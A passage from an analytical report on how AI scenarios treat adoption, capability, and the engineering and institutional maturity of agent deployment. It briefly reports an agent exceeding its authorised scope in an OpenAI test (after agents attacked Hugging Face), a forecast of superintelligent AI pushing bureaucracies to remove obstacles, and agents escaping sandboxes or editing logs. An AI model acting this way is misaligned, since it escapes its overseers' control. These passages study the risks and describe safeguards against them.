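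Whether adoption jumps across the whole economy depends on how similar the thresholds are between jobs. If a mistake in a hospital costs £100,000 and a check still costs £2, the hospital should keep checking until errors fall below one in 50,000, which would take about ten years at the same rate of improvement. When thresholds differ this much between jobs, many small jumps at different times can add up to a fairly smooth rise in adoption.

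Competition could bring the jumps closer together. In its high-adoption scenarios, the Government Office for Science assumes that AI becomes much cheaper than employing a person for the same job. Firms that adopt it early then outcompete the others, and some accept legal risks to do so. In "Transformation Economy", firms face this pressure while capability continues on trend. From 2029 AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks, and large, sudden shifts in employment begin the same year. A planner who saw only the employment figures could then easily mistake an ordinary year of AI progress for a breakthrough.

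## Adoption as a separate axis or a result of capability

At the firm with the invoice agent, adoption eventually followed capability. The clerks stopped checking once errors became rare enough. If an insurer had required a signature for every payment, errors could have kept falling without changing how the firm used the agent. Scenario authors have to decide how often adoption will fail to follow capability, and they take five approaches. Some make capability one axis and a measure of readiness for AI another. Others score adoption separately but expect it to follow capability. Others leave adoption out because they consider it a consequence of capability, merge the two, or treat adoption as the factor that sets the pace of everything else.

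### Crossing capability with readiness

The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) has two axes. The first, AI advancement, is the pace and scale of progress in AI's capabilities and autonomy. The second, workforce readiness, is the extent to which workers have the skills for an AI-driven economy.

| | Limited readiness | Widespread readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential AI advancement | "The Age of Displacement": businesses automate faster than people can retrain, and unemployment spikes | "Supercharged Progress": many jobs disappear, but new ones grow quickly and people direct groups of agents |
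| Incremental AI advancement | "Stalled Progress": productivity growth is patchy, and firms and places with AI expertise take most of the gains | "Co-Pilot Economy": AI mostly helps people do their jobs, with little mass automation |

In "Stalled Progress", AI advances steadily despite the scenario's name, but prosperity stalls because workers lack the skills to use AI well. The grid therefore includes a future in which AI improves and the economy hardly benefits, which a planner with only a capability axis could easily miss.

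Readiness differs from adoption, though. In "The Age of Displacement", workers are unprepared, and adoption is high partly because businesses automate to make up for the shortage of skilled people. Automation has also become much cheaper than retraining. Readiness seems to have more influence on whether AI helps people or replaces them than on how much firms use it. The World Economic Forum treats adoption as an outcome, listing the share of businesses scaling up AI agents (23% at the start) alongside unemployment and wage inequality. Both of its scenarios with exponential progress have agents throughout the economy, so the grid has no future in which AI becomes very capable but firms don't use it.

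Neither axis is easy to measure. The World Economic Forum acknowledges that there is no authoritative or standard global measure of AI literacy, and it gives no starting value. For capability, it uses the average score of the top five models on MMMU, a test of understanding text and images across many subjects. That average was already 84.2, so if the maximum is 100, it can rise by only about 16 points whether progress is incremental or exponential. A planner in 2028 would therefore struggle to tell from these two indicators which scenario she was in.

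### Scoring adoption separately but expecting it to follow

The Government Office for Science gives adoption its own axis. Its 2026 scenarios have these scores out of 5:

| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | What drives or limits adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | Public opposition, legal liability, unreliable systems, slow organisations |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | Cheap open models, but legal limits and security worries |
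| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | Economic pressure, but too little computing power |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | AI that costs less than staff, and competition from firms built around it |
| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | An arms race and economic pressure, with some limits on computing power |

No scenario combines high capability with low adoption. Adoption ranges from 1 to 3 in the scenarios with the lowest capability and is at least 4 in the others. (The office's description of the chart for "Augmented Growth" puts adoption at 3 to 4, which hardly changes the pattern.) The two scores have a correlation of about 0.67, but with five hand-picked scenarios, this reflects the authors' assumptions and is weak evidence about the world.

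The office's main assumption is that higher capability will generally increase adoption, because more reliable systems have more uses and people trust them more. It concedes that adoption could be lower despite high capability if access is heavily restricted, or if organisational, legal and cultural barriers remain, in which case fewer people might lose their jobs.

The capability and adoption scores differ most in "Open Frontier" and "Transformation Economy", and adoption is higher in both. In the simple adjustment model, it is easier to produce a future where capability is well ahead of adoption, since organisations can take years to catch up with better AI but can't get far ahead of what it can do. "Open Frontier" is still plausible, because even a capability score of 1 means much better systems than those of 2026. But the scenario set has no future with capability well ahead of adoption,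 and such a future deserves a place at least as much.

The scenarios also treat public opposition inconsistently. In "Slow Burn", populist parties campaign against AI, and some organisations decide not to use it. In "Transformation Economy", populist parties also campaign against AI, large protests take place, and AI has become the decisive political issue, yet adoption gets the top score. The office may believe that the savings from very capable AI would outweigh any opposition. That could be true for a software company with foreign competitors, but it is less plausible for schools and courts.

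A writer could fill the gap without new technology. Suppose AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks by 2030, as in "Augmented Growth". In 2028 a court holds a hospital fully liable for an AI agent's mistake, and insurers stop covering decisions that no person has approved. Parliament then requires a named person to sign off every diagnosis, loan and dismissal. Capability would score 3 and adoption perhaps 2. Domestic competition would do little to undermine the law, since every domestic firm would be bound equally.

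The office's method makes that last step difficult to include. The office wants to test British policies against the scenarios, so it leaves out British government policy interventions. That is sensible for testing, but it removes one of the most likely causes of low adoption. The office notes that public trust could be among the most important influences on adoption, particularly if distrust led to significant government intervention.

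A single adoption score also doesn't distinguish how widely people use AI from how much they let it do alone. "Augmented Growth" scores 4 even though people limit the agents' access and autonomy. "Open Frontier" scores only 3, but firms there often give their systems extensive access and autonomy. Two separate scores could describe a future in which everyone uses AI but only lets it act with permission.

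### Leaving adoption out as a consequence

The Centre for Future Generations decided against an adoption axis because it expected four other factors to determine uptake. Omitting the axis keeps the set of parameters small and avoids counting the same cause twice, since those factors overlap heavily with the existing parameters.

All four factors (capability, the developers in the field, guardrails and competition) concern the supply of AI, though, rather than its buyers. The centre's parameters would not distinguish between two countries with access to the same products from the same companies, even if only one had cautious auditors and strict liability laws.

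Working out adoption from other factors also requires knowing whether each factor speeds it up or slows it down. According to the centre, an arms race delays commercial products, but in the British "Take-Off" scenario, it speeds up adoption. Both could happen at once if developers keep their best models from the public while governments rush them into critical systems. In that case, public and government adoption need separate rules.

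The centre's threshold for rapid uptake, a billion weekly users, is also out of date. According to the Government Office for Science, ChatGPT alone had about 800 million weekly users by late 2025, up from roughly 200 million in mid-2024. The world is about to cross the threshold, so the outcome is no longer very uncertain, and we would learn little from it about whether any of those users would let an agent pay a supplier. Leaving out the number of users was probably right, but a measure of autonomy would have been harder to dismiss.

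The centre leaves out job losses for a similar reason. It argues that they depend largely on how autonomous AI is, which its parameter for automated AI research partly captures. Two of the British scenarios are a counterexample. Agents automate a large share of AI research in both "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", but labour displacement scores 2 in the first and 4 in the second.

### Merging capability and adoption

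The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly suggests that AI's ability to replace human work and the speed of adoption might be a useful pair of axes. He then merges them into one axis, "the scale and size of impact", because he is interested in how fast the economy reorganises around AI. This leaves the second axis of a two-axis grid for whether companies use AI to do existing work more cheaply or to do more than before.

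O'Reilly's evidence is weak support for merging capability and adoption into one axis. He cites a McKinsey estimate that current technology could in theory automate about 57% of American work hours, and a Yale study that found no massive shift of workers between occupations from 2022 to 2025. He concludes that deployment seems to be the limiting factor. If capability and adoption are that far apart, a planner has more reason to track them separately.

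Capability and adoption could share one axis if impact always depended on whichever was lower and the planner cared only about impact. Even then, two scenarios with the same low impact could differ in how much AI use could still grow. Suppose firms use AI for 5% of work hours. If AI could do 57%, its use could grow more than tenfold without a better model, but if it could do only 6%, firms would already be near the limit.

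AI keeps improving but is adopted gradually in both of O'Reilly's low-impact scenarios, while it advances and spreads quickly in both high-impact ones. Because this axis combines capability with adoption, it leaves out a plateau in capability and a future where mediocre AI spreads everywhere. O'Reilly also mentions a finding that companies are laying people off because of AI's potential, not its performance. Such layoffs depend on what managers expect, so they could happen before capability or adoption has risen much.

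*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses a more precise version of a merged axis. In its economic model, AI automates a growing share of cognitive work. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030 and raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point. In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, the economy grows by 15% a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

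The economic model is described as translating paths of AI capability into economic results, but the share of work that AI performs also depends on adoption. Treating capability and adoption as one factor has little effect on the output calculation, because output depends on how much work AI does, whatever limits that amount. But a government that wants to change the result needs to know which factor is the limit. If it is weak AI models, regulating the use of AI in offices will have little effect until the models improve.

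### Treating adoption as what sets the pace

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy slowly, even if the technology improves fast. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on their work, Narayanan divides the process into invention, innovation and diffusion. A large language model is an invention, and building a code editor around it is innovation. Diffusion begins when individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and continues as people adapt what they do to the tool. He stresses that the gap between models and products is big, and that testing a model does not show whether a product is useful.

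*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the AI Futures Project (the group behind *AI 2027*), quotes much of their evidence for slow diffusion before disputing it. Narayanan and Kapoor had examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One tool for detecting sepsis seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because engineers couldn't safely let them learn from unlimited mistakes. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

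Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these limits would remain even if AI research sped up enormously. In a later guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, they say many of the limits are outside the AI systems, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. A scenario author who agrees would focus on adoption and treat the capability path as a minor variation. But those scenarios would be nearly useless if very fast capability growth did change everything. According to dkalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor don't rule out superintelligence, but they reject the idea that it will arrive within a few years and don't try to describe the more distant future in which it might exist.

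One of the AI Futures Project's two main objections is that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones will set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in making clinical decisions, mostly without needing a hospital to approve a system. This is good evidence that AI use can spread fast when individuals can start on their own, but much weaker evidence about autonomy, because a doctor who asks ChatGPT to look for problems in a treatment plan still makes the decision. The examples of the sepsis tool and the chatbot are therefore compatible, because AI use can spread in months even if permission for AI to act on its own takes decades.

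The second objection is more serious for scenario design. In *AI 2027*, the most important adopters are AI laboratories, the government and the military. Laboratories face little regulation, have the skills to use their own models and can start immediately. If using these models speeds up AI research, capability can grow very quickly while hospitals and accountants are still running trials. The AI Futures Project expects superintelligent AI to then overcome the remaining obstacles to adoption, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

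The first half of that argument has some support from experience. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that write and edit entire files. That change didn't require any outside customer to adopt anything. The second half is much more speculative. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that even if models improve quickly, automating the economy still means dealing with court cases, compliance, old computer systems and political opposition. For example, a superintelligent adviser might help a minister draft a better liability law, but the legislature would still have to pass it.

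AI use inside laboratories therefore belongs with the capability path, because it mainly affects how quickly better models arrive. Use by everyone else can have its own axis. Putting both on one axis makes a scenario with fast automated research and slow office automation look contradictory, although both camps' arguments allow for it.

### What the two camps agree on

At a workshop in July 2025, members of both camps spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. This led to a joint statement, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues' *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025, also published in the magazine Asterisk). In the statement, the relationship between capability and adoption depends on how capable AI has become.

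The dividing line is "strong AGI", meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people can, faster and more cheaply. Before that point, both camps expect fairly gradual adoption, with industries handing over tasks as they become convinced that AI is reliable enough and as they build the necessary infrastructure and new ways of working. Both also think AI could match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still fail to book a flight on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. Even Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the result would not be normal if someone developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade.

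The camps disagree about how strong AGI would come about. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al.) expects it to follow from automated AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers can't build it in a laboratory alone, because it would need long feedback from real-world use. Neither view leaves much room for a long period in which strong AGI exists and hardly anyone uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor think widespread use has to come first, while the AI Futures Project thinks strong AGI would soon remove the barriers to its own use, though a company could have it in secret for a dangerous interval. Both camps want governments to watch for that.

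The agreement dates from November 2025, and Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast of an intelligence explosion earlier, to 2027. An earlier date would shorten the gradual period, but the rule about what happens before and after strong AGI could still be right.

By this rule, the combination missing from the British scenarios probably belongs at a capability score of 3, which means AI that matches an average person at most cognitive tasks and is well short of strong AGI. According to Kapoor and colleagues, adoption should still be gradual at that level, yet the Government Office for Science scores it 4 or 5 in both scenarios with that level of capability. A scenario with capability at 3 and adoption at 2 would fit the views of both camps. It would be much harder to defend a scenario in which capability stayed at 5 and adoption at 2 for more than a short time.

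### When to start a retraining scheme

Suppose a government in 2027 can afford one large retraining scheme for office workers and needs two years to set it up. Its starting date would depend on which of the five treatments of adoption it used.

| Treatment of adoption | When the government would start |
|---|---|
| Crossed with capability through readiness | Now, because better skills help at either speed of AI progress |
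| Scored separately but expected to follow capability | When AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks |
| Left out as a consequence | When capability, guardrails and competition make wide use likely |
| Merged with capability | When data on jobs and output show an effect |
| Sets the pace | When firms in a particular industry begin to hand over work |

Suppose AI can do most of a remote worker's tasks by 2029, and firms adopt it quickly enough that heavy job losses begin in 2030. If retraining courses take two years to set up, a government that started when AI reached that capability would open them in 2031, a year after the losses began. A government that waited for the job losses would open them in 2032.

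If liability law and cautious managers delayed the job losses until 2037, a scheme triggered by the capability signal would still open its courses in 2031, six years early, and many people would train for jobs that did not yet exist. Triggering it by job losses would again make it two years late. Starting work on it in 2027 would make it one year early in the fast case and eight years early in the slow one.

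The capability signal is better in the fast case and much worse in the slow one. It is probably best to do the cheap preparation now, such as designing courses and passing the necessary law, and to start paying for places when firms begin to hand work to AI. That would remove most of the two-year delay without committing the whole budget to a guess about adoption. A government that tested its plans only against the British scenarios would probably not see the need for this, because none of them combines AI that capable with adoption that low.

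## Engineering maturity of agent deployment

Firms hand work to an agent when they trust it, and that trust depends partly on the software around the model. Engineering maturity is how well that software makes the agent reliable in real use, shows people what the agent is doing, limits the harm it can do and lets people undo its mistakes. Scenario authors can vary engineering maturity separately from capability if engineers can improve the software while the model stays the same, but not if most of the improvement comes with each new model.

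### The parts around the model

The software around an agent like the wholesaler's has at least nine parts, and each can be crude or well developed.

| Part | Immature version | Mature version |
|---|---|---|
| Task specification | "Process the invoices" | Written rules for what counts as finished, what to refuse and when to ask |
| Tools | A general login to the accounting system | A few narrow functions, such as "find order" and "draft payment", that reject bad input |
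| Memory | Whatever still fits in the conversation | A dated store of past decisions that staff can correct |
| Checks | The agent rereads its own answer | Separate software compares each invoice with the order, the ledger and the supplier's bank details |
| Permissions | The finance director's password | The agent's own account, which can draft payments but not release them |
| Logging | The final answer | Every action and the data behind it, in a record the agent can't edit |
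| Containment | The office network and the open internet | An isolated environment that reaches only listed systems and has an off switch |
| Recovery | A supplier phones about a duplicate payment | Payments wait a few hours before they leave, and staff can reverse any booking |
| Connection to existing software | The agent copies figures from one screen to another | A tested interface that copes with outages and changed formats |

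Most of the right-hand column is ordinary software engineering, and some firms already do it. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams with agents in real use. One team's agents investigate faults in live systems and write bug reports for engineers, but have read-only access. Other teams test an agent's changes in a sandbox, an isolated environment, before they reach the real system. Another gives its agent the same access rights as the employee using it. Old software is harder to deal with, and in five of the 20 cases the security and compliance requirements of existing systems reduced what the agent could do or where the team could use it.

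Logging matters because an agent can reach a correct result through a bad process. An invoice agent that pays the right amount after searching through the payroll files would pass any test of the final result. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) therefore recommends measuring everything an agent does during a task. For agents that act on outside systems or keep a memory, it adds recoverability and governability to the properties usually tested.

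### What checks can do for a fixed model

In the earlier example of a 100-step job, an agent that got each step right 99% of the time finished 37% of jobs, and one with a tenth of the errors finished 90%. Checks that catch and repair nine errors in ten give the same improvement without a new model. If e is the error rate per step, c is the share of errors that the checks catch and repair, and n is the number of steps, then

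chance of finishing = (1 − e(1 − c))^n

With an error rate of 1% per step, the results are:

| Errors caught and repaired | 100-step job | 1,000-step job |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | Less than 0.01% |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| 9 in 10 | 90% | 37% |
| 99 in 100 | 99% | 90% |

Longer jobs quickly offset gains in reliability. To keep the same success rate, a firm that moves from 100-step to 1,000-step jobs needs a model that makes a tenth as many errors per step, or checks that miss a tenth as large a share of them.

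The formula assumes that one unrepaired error ruins the job, that errors are independent, that checks work equally well on all errors and that repairs are sound. Independence is the easiest assumption to test, and it doesn't hold. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeds every time on about a third, fails every time on another third and has mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, its overall success rate is 50%. A second try after each failure would raise that to 75% if attempts were independent, but to only 58% with METR's pattern, because retries don't help with tasks that the model always fails.

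Clustered errors also make checks less valuable within a job. Suppose the agent makes no errors on nine jobs in ten but gets one step in ten wrong on the others, perhaps because those suppliers send handwritten invoices. The average error rate is still 1%, but the agent finishes 90% of jobs without checks, and checks that repair nine errors in ten raise this to only 94%.

Shared blind spots are worse. If the checker is a copy of the agent's model, it may misread an ambiguous order in the same way. Suppose it can never catch a fifth of the errors and catches nine in ten of the rest. If errors are independent, the agent then finishes the 100-step job 76% of the time instead of 90%. The result is the same if the checker catches nine in ten of all errors but a fifth of its repairs introduce a new mistake.

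Checks also interrupt correct work. If one correct step in 50 sets off an alarm, each 100-step job stops about twice for no reason, and clerks who mostly see false alarms may start to approve everything.

Some fields have no quick way to check an agent's work. Coding agents can compile their programs and run tests, as Pan and colleagues point out, but a team whose agent handles insurance approvals may learn of a mistake only from a financial loss or a patient's delayed approval. Engineering maturity will probably rise faster in software than in insurance, even if both industries use the same models.

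### The same model in different harnesses

The most striking measurement of a harness effect comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports the model's scores in two harnesses on a benchmark of unfamiliar games. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

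| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, about $49,800 | 96.7%, about $23,500 |
| High | 54.8%, about $40,700 | 99.9%, about $18,800 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, about $26,100 | 98.6%, about $17,300 |

The usual comparison, 62.7% against 99.9%, uses each harness's best result, and those results came from different effort settings. When both harnesses run at the same setting, the gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. The better harness also cost less at every setting. Even with reasoning effort set to none, it beat the Standard harness at maximum effort by 34 points.

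Part of Astra's success still comes from the model. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises news reports, including TNW's own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored in the Standard harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the effect of retaining reasoning and condensing conversations, using Sol as its example. If the tripling it reports applies to the 7.8%, Sol would score about 23% in the better harness, while Astra scores 63% in the Standard one. The better harness would then remove about a sixth of Sol's failures and 96% of Astra's at maximum effort. This suggests that good engineering helps a better model more, although two models on one benchmark are not enough to establish it.

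Strands Agents claims an even larger effect, saying that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% in its open-source harness, compared with a listed score of 30%. This claim deserves less weight than ARC Prize's figures because the developer is describing its own product and anyone can tune a harness to the benchmark's public games.

On METR's software tasks, harnesses have made much less difference. METR changed its evaluation software in January 2026 and ran three models on the new tasks in both the old and new systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% time horizon was 56 minutes in one system and 57 in the other, and OpenAI's o3's was 116 and 119. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the practical improvement during 2025 came from Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding harnesses, Claude Code and Codex. But according to a note added later, METR had tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude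 Code and found no significant difference.

The most likely explanation is that a harness matters most when it provides something the model would otherwise lack. The Standard harness on ARC-AGI-3 leaves out the model's earlier reasoning, while both of METR's systems seem to have provided what self-contained software tasks require. Ordinary office work is often closer to the ARC case. The invoice agent can't determine whether someone paid a bill last month unless it can search the ledger, however capable its model is.

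### How far reliability trails capability

METR's 50% and 80% time horizons describe the same model at two levels of reliability. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. The paper's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, or about a tenth as long.

The size of the gap depends on b, the slope of the fitted curve. If h is the 50% horizon, the horizon at any success rate p is

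h · (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

For Opus 4.6, the two horizons imply that b is about 0.6. The same curve would put the 99% horizon at about 20 seconds, though this is an extrapolation, not a measurement. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks and the result would depend heavily on the method. Still, a finance director who reads "12 hours" should know that the horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises.

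Some of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons comes from the curve fit. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, and fitting those failures flattens the curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. When METR recalculated as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell to nine hours and the 80% horizon rose to over two hours, a ratio of about four. METR also tried giving all models the same slope, which predicted results on unseen tasks better than any alternative and produced a ratio of about five.

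METR finds similar trends for the 50% and 80% time horizons, so the gap between them has been fairly stable, whatever its true size. With a doubling every four months, the 80% horizon reaches a given length about nine months after the 50% horizon if the gap is fivefold, and about 13 months after if it is tenfold. Consistent with this, the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is close to the 60 minutes that METR estimated for the 50% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year earlier.

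This kind of reliability depends on capability and lags behind it. The lag would not close by itself during a plateau, because both horizons belong to the same model, and if one stopped growing the other would too. Anyone who wanted 80% reliability on 12-hour tasks would then have to get it from engineering.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found a looser connection between the two. The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, changed data formats and injected tool faults with 20% probability. They scored the agents on 12 metrics of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

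One of the metrics, outcome consistency, can distinguish between agents with the same accuracy. It is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that always succeeds on the same 60% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1. An agent with a 60% chance of success on every task scores 0.04 over many attempts. A firm can learn which tasks the first agent fails and stop assigning them to it, but it can't predict which attempts the second will fail.

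Over 24 months of new models, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Recent models break fewer rules and are better calibrated, so answers given with 80% confidence are correct closer to 80% of the time. Consistency has barely improved, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Rewording a request still made many models perform worse.

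This is good evidence that better models alone have not produced dependable agents. It is much weaker evidence about engineering, because Rabanser and colleagues used a single harness for each benchmark and acknowledge that others could give quite different results. They also address the objection that a capable enough model would be reliable anyway, accepting it for a model that never fails but arguing that current models are far from that on realistic tasks. (Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, are coauthors.) Their argument weakens as accuracy rises, because an agent with 90% accuracy can't score below 0.64 on outcome consistency and one with 99% accuracy can't score below 0.96, so the two measures eventually converge.

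### How much autonomy agents get

Developers have often made agents reliable by limiting what they do. Pan and colleagues also surveyed practitioners between July and October 2025 and analysed 86 systems in production or pilot use. In 68% of these systems, the agent takes at most about ten steps before a person intervenes, and 74% rely on people to evaluate the output. In 16 of the 20 interviewed cases, the agent follows a workflow the team set in advance. Limiting the number of steps makes sense given the arithmetic above, since an agent with a 99% chance of success at each step completes ten steps 90% of the time.

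Only 60 survey respondents answered the question about steps, and only 31 answered the one about evaluation. People from the researchers' own professional networks are probably overrepresented. The figures exclude teams whose agents never reached users. Models have improved a lot since the survey, so typical limits may now be looser.

Individual users seem to loosen the limits on agents as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people supervise Claude Code. New users let it run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. They seem to replace advance approval with watching the agent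 and stepping in.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. The growth was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang".

That may be right, though smooth growth isn't strong evidence for it. People take several weeks to switch to a new model and learn what it can do, so growth caused by better models could also look smooth. Users who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. The longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled.

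Claude Code is a coding tool, so Anthropic also sampled 998,481 actions that agents took through its public API, which lets other companies' software use its models. Anthropic had Claude classify the actions. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions. About 73% seemed to have a person involved, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. Nearly half were in software engineering, and finance accounted for a few per cent at most. The sample gives extra weight to agents that take many small actions, and Anthropic can't see safeguards in its customers' own systems.

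How much autonomy an agent is given is also a poor measure of engineering maturity. A careless user can approve all of an agent's actions in advance even if it has no safeguards, and a cautious bank may require signatures even when the agent has excellent safeguards.

### What a better model can replace

Much of the engineering around today's agents may be temporary. In another ARC-AGI-3 test, GPT-6 Astra could write and run its own code. ARC Prize reports that, for a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program to find routes, extended it to handle combat and moving patrols, and wrote another to compare its predictions with what it observed. A team that had spent months writing similar software for an older model would have had little further use for it.

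Better models may also stay within their instructions more often. After its agents attacked the software company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether models exceed their intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI was testing its own models, and a score of zero doesn't mean that the risk is zero. If Astra had 100 independent attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. But the fall from 48% is hard to dismiss, and it came from a change of model.

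New models can also temporarily reduce maturity. Pan and colleagues found teams whose prompts and tests depended so closely on one model's behavior that a newer model broke the agent's workflow. These teams kept old models running alongside the new ones. A scenario in which models improve every few months should therefore include some engineering that firms have to redo, or that they never start because they expect the next model to make it unnecessary.

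A better model can take over a large share of three of the nine parts: interpreting the task, writing tools and choosing what to remember. The finance director still has to decide what she wants, such as whether to pay small suppliers early, but a capable agent will notice that her instructions don't cover this and ask her.

A good agent can only partly replace checks, recovery and connections to existing software. It can spot a suspicious total, work out which bookings to reverse and write an interface to a twenty-year-old stock system. But it can't produce a delivery note that nobody kept, restore a backup that nobody made, or connect to the stock system if the owner refuses.

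Permissions, logging and containment have to come from outside the model because they must work even when the model is wrong. Whoever owns the data has to decide who can access it. An auditor can't rely on a log that the agent can edit, and a sandbox can't contain an agent that can open it from the inside. A capable agent could write most of the code for all three, which would make them cheaper, but people would still have to set the rules and control access. The security incidents of 2026 suggest that these controls need to get stronger as agents improve.

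Scenario authors would therefore do better to give engineering maturity two scores, one for an agent's reliability on ordinary tasks and one for the controls over it. Reliability should mostly follow capability, though good checks and harnesses add some. Controls can be strong or weak at almost any level of capability. For example, banks had access rights and audit logs long before they had agents. A scenario for 2030 could coherently combine very capable agents with weak controls, such as a shared password for the finance director's account. It could also combine mediocre agents with excellent controls, although firms would still have to keep the agents' tasks short or easy to check.

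## Institutional maturity of agent deployment

Software can hold a payment until a person approves it, but the firm still has to decide who approves it, what they should check, and who bears the loss if they miss a mistake. Institutional maturity covers decisions like these, along with the laws, audits and insurance that influence them. AI laboratories control very little of this, so institutional maturity could easily change at a different speed from capability.

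### Seven parts and who controls them

| Part | What a planner could observe | Who controls it | Rough time for a big change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesigned work processes | Firms that have changed who does what, instead of adding AI to the old steps | Managers | One to six years |
| Staff skills | Staff who can use an agent, and staff who can spot its mistakes | Workers and employers | Months to use one, years to supervise it well |
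| Responsibility for errors | Named owners, contract terms, court rulings | Managers, courts, legislatures | Months in a firm, years in law |
| Audit and certification | Agents that an outsider has examined against a standard | Auditors and standards bodies | Several years |
| Insurance | Cover on offer, exclusions, premiums | Insurers | A year for new terms, several for reliable prices |
| Regulation | Duties in force, as opposed to laws passed | Legislatures and regulators | Two to seven years |
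| Public trust | Repeated surveys, customers who refuse to deal with agents | Nobody in particular | Days to fall, years to recover |

The times are rough judgements, since nobody has measured most of them. The history of Guardian Life, an American insurer, gives a sense of the slow end for work processes. *Grow Enterprise AI Maturity for Bottom-Line Impact* (Woerner, 2025) describes how the firm began a digital overhaul after a new chief executive took over in 2020. Before it could use AI widely, it had to upgrade old mainframe systems and bring scattered data together. A pilot then cut the time for an employee-benefits proposal from 5–7 days to 24 hours, and Guardian planned to move it beyond the pilot stage in 2026. Better models might have shortened the work on the old systems, but they would not have removed the need for it.

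Responsibility is easier to change inside a firm than in law. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) proposes five levels of allowed autonomy, based on how much accountability an organisation is willing to accept. At level 1, an agent does a limited task when a person asks for it. At level 3, it carries out several steps under supervision, and people can interrupt or reverse them. At levels 4 and 5, the organisation relies increasingly on rules set in advance and finally delegates authority. The paper predicts that most real agents will stay at levels 1 to 3. The wholesaler's invoice agent stays at the same level after a model upgrade unless the finance director changes it, although she might do so if the new model is much better.

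An insurer might want an outside opinion on an agent, but methods for auditing agents are still poor. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) rated the engineering of 30 publicly available agents from their code and documentation, using language models as judges. The results were the same in 27 of 30 cases when the judges saw the same evidence again, but in only 11 of 22 when they saw a different selection of evidence. An insurer can't rely much on a certificate that depends on which files the auditor read. The method was still in development, however, and the paper doesn't claim to have validated it.

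Insurers price risks from past claims. If firms replace the model inside their agents every few months, claims from two years ago will involve agents that no longer exist. Fast capability growth could therefore slow the development of insurance for agents.

### A maturity model for agent governance

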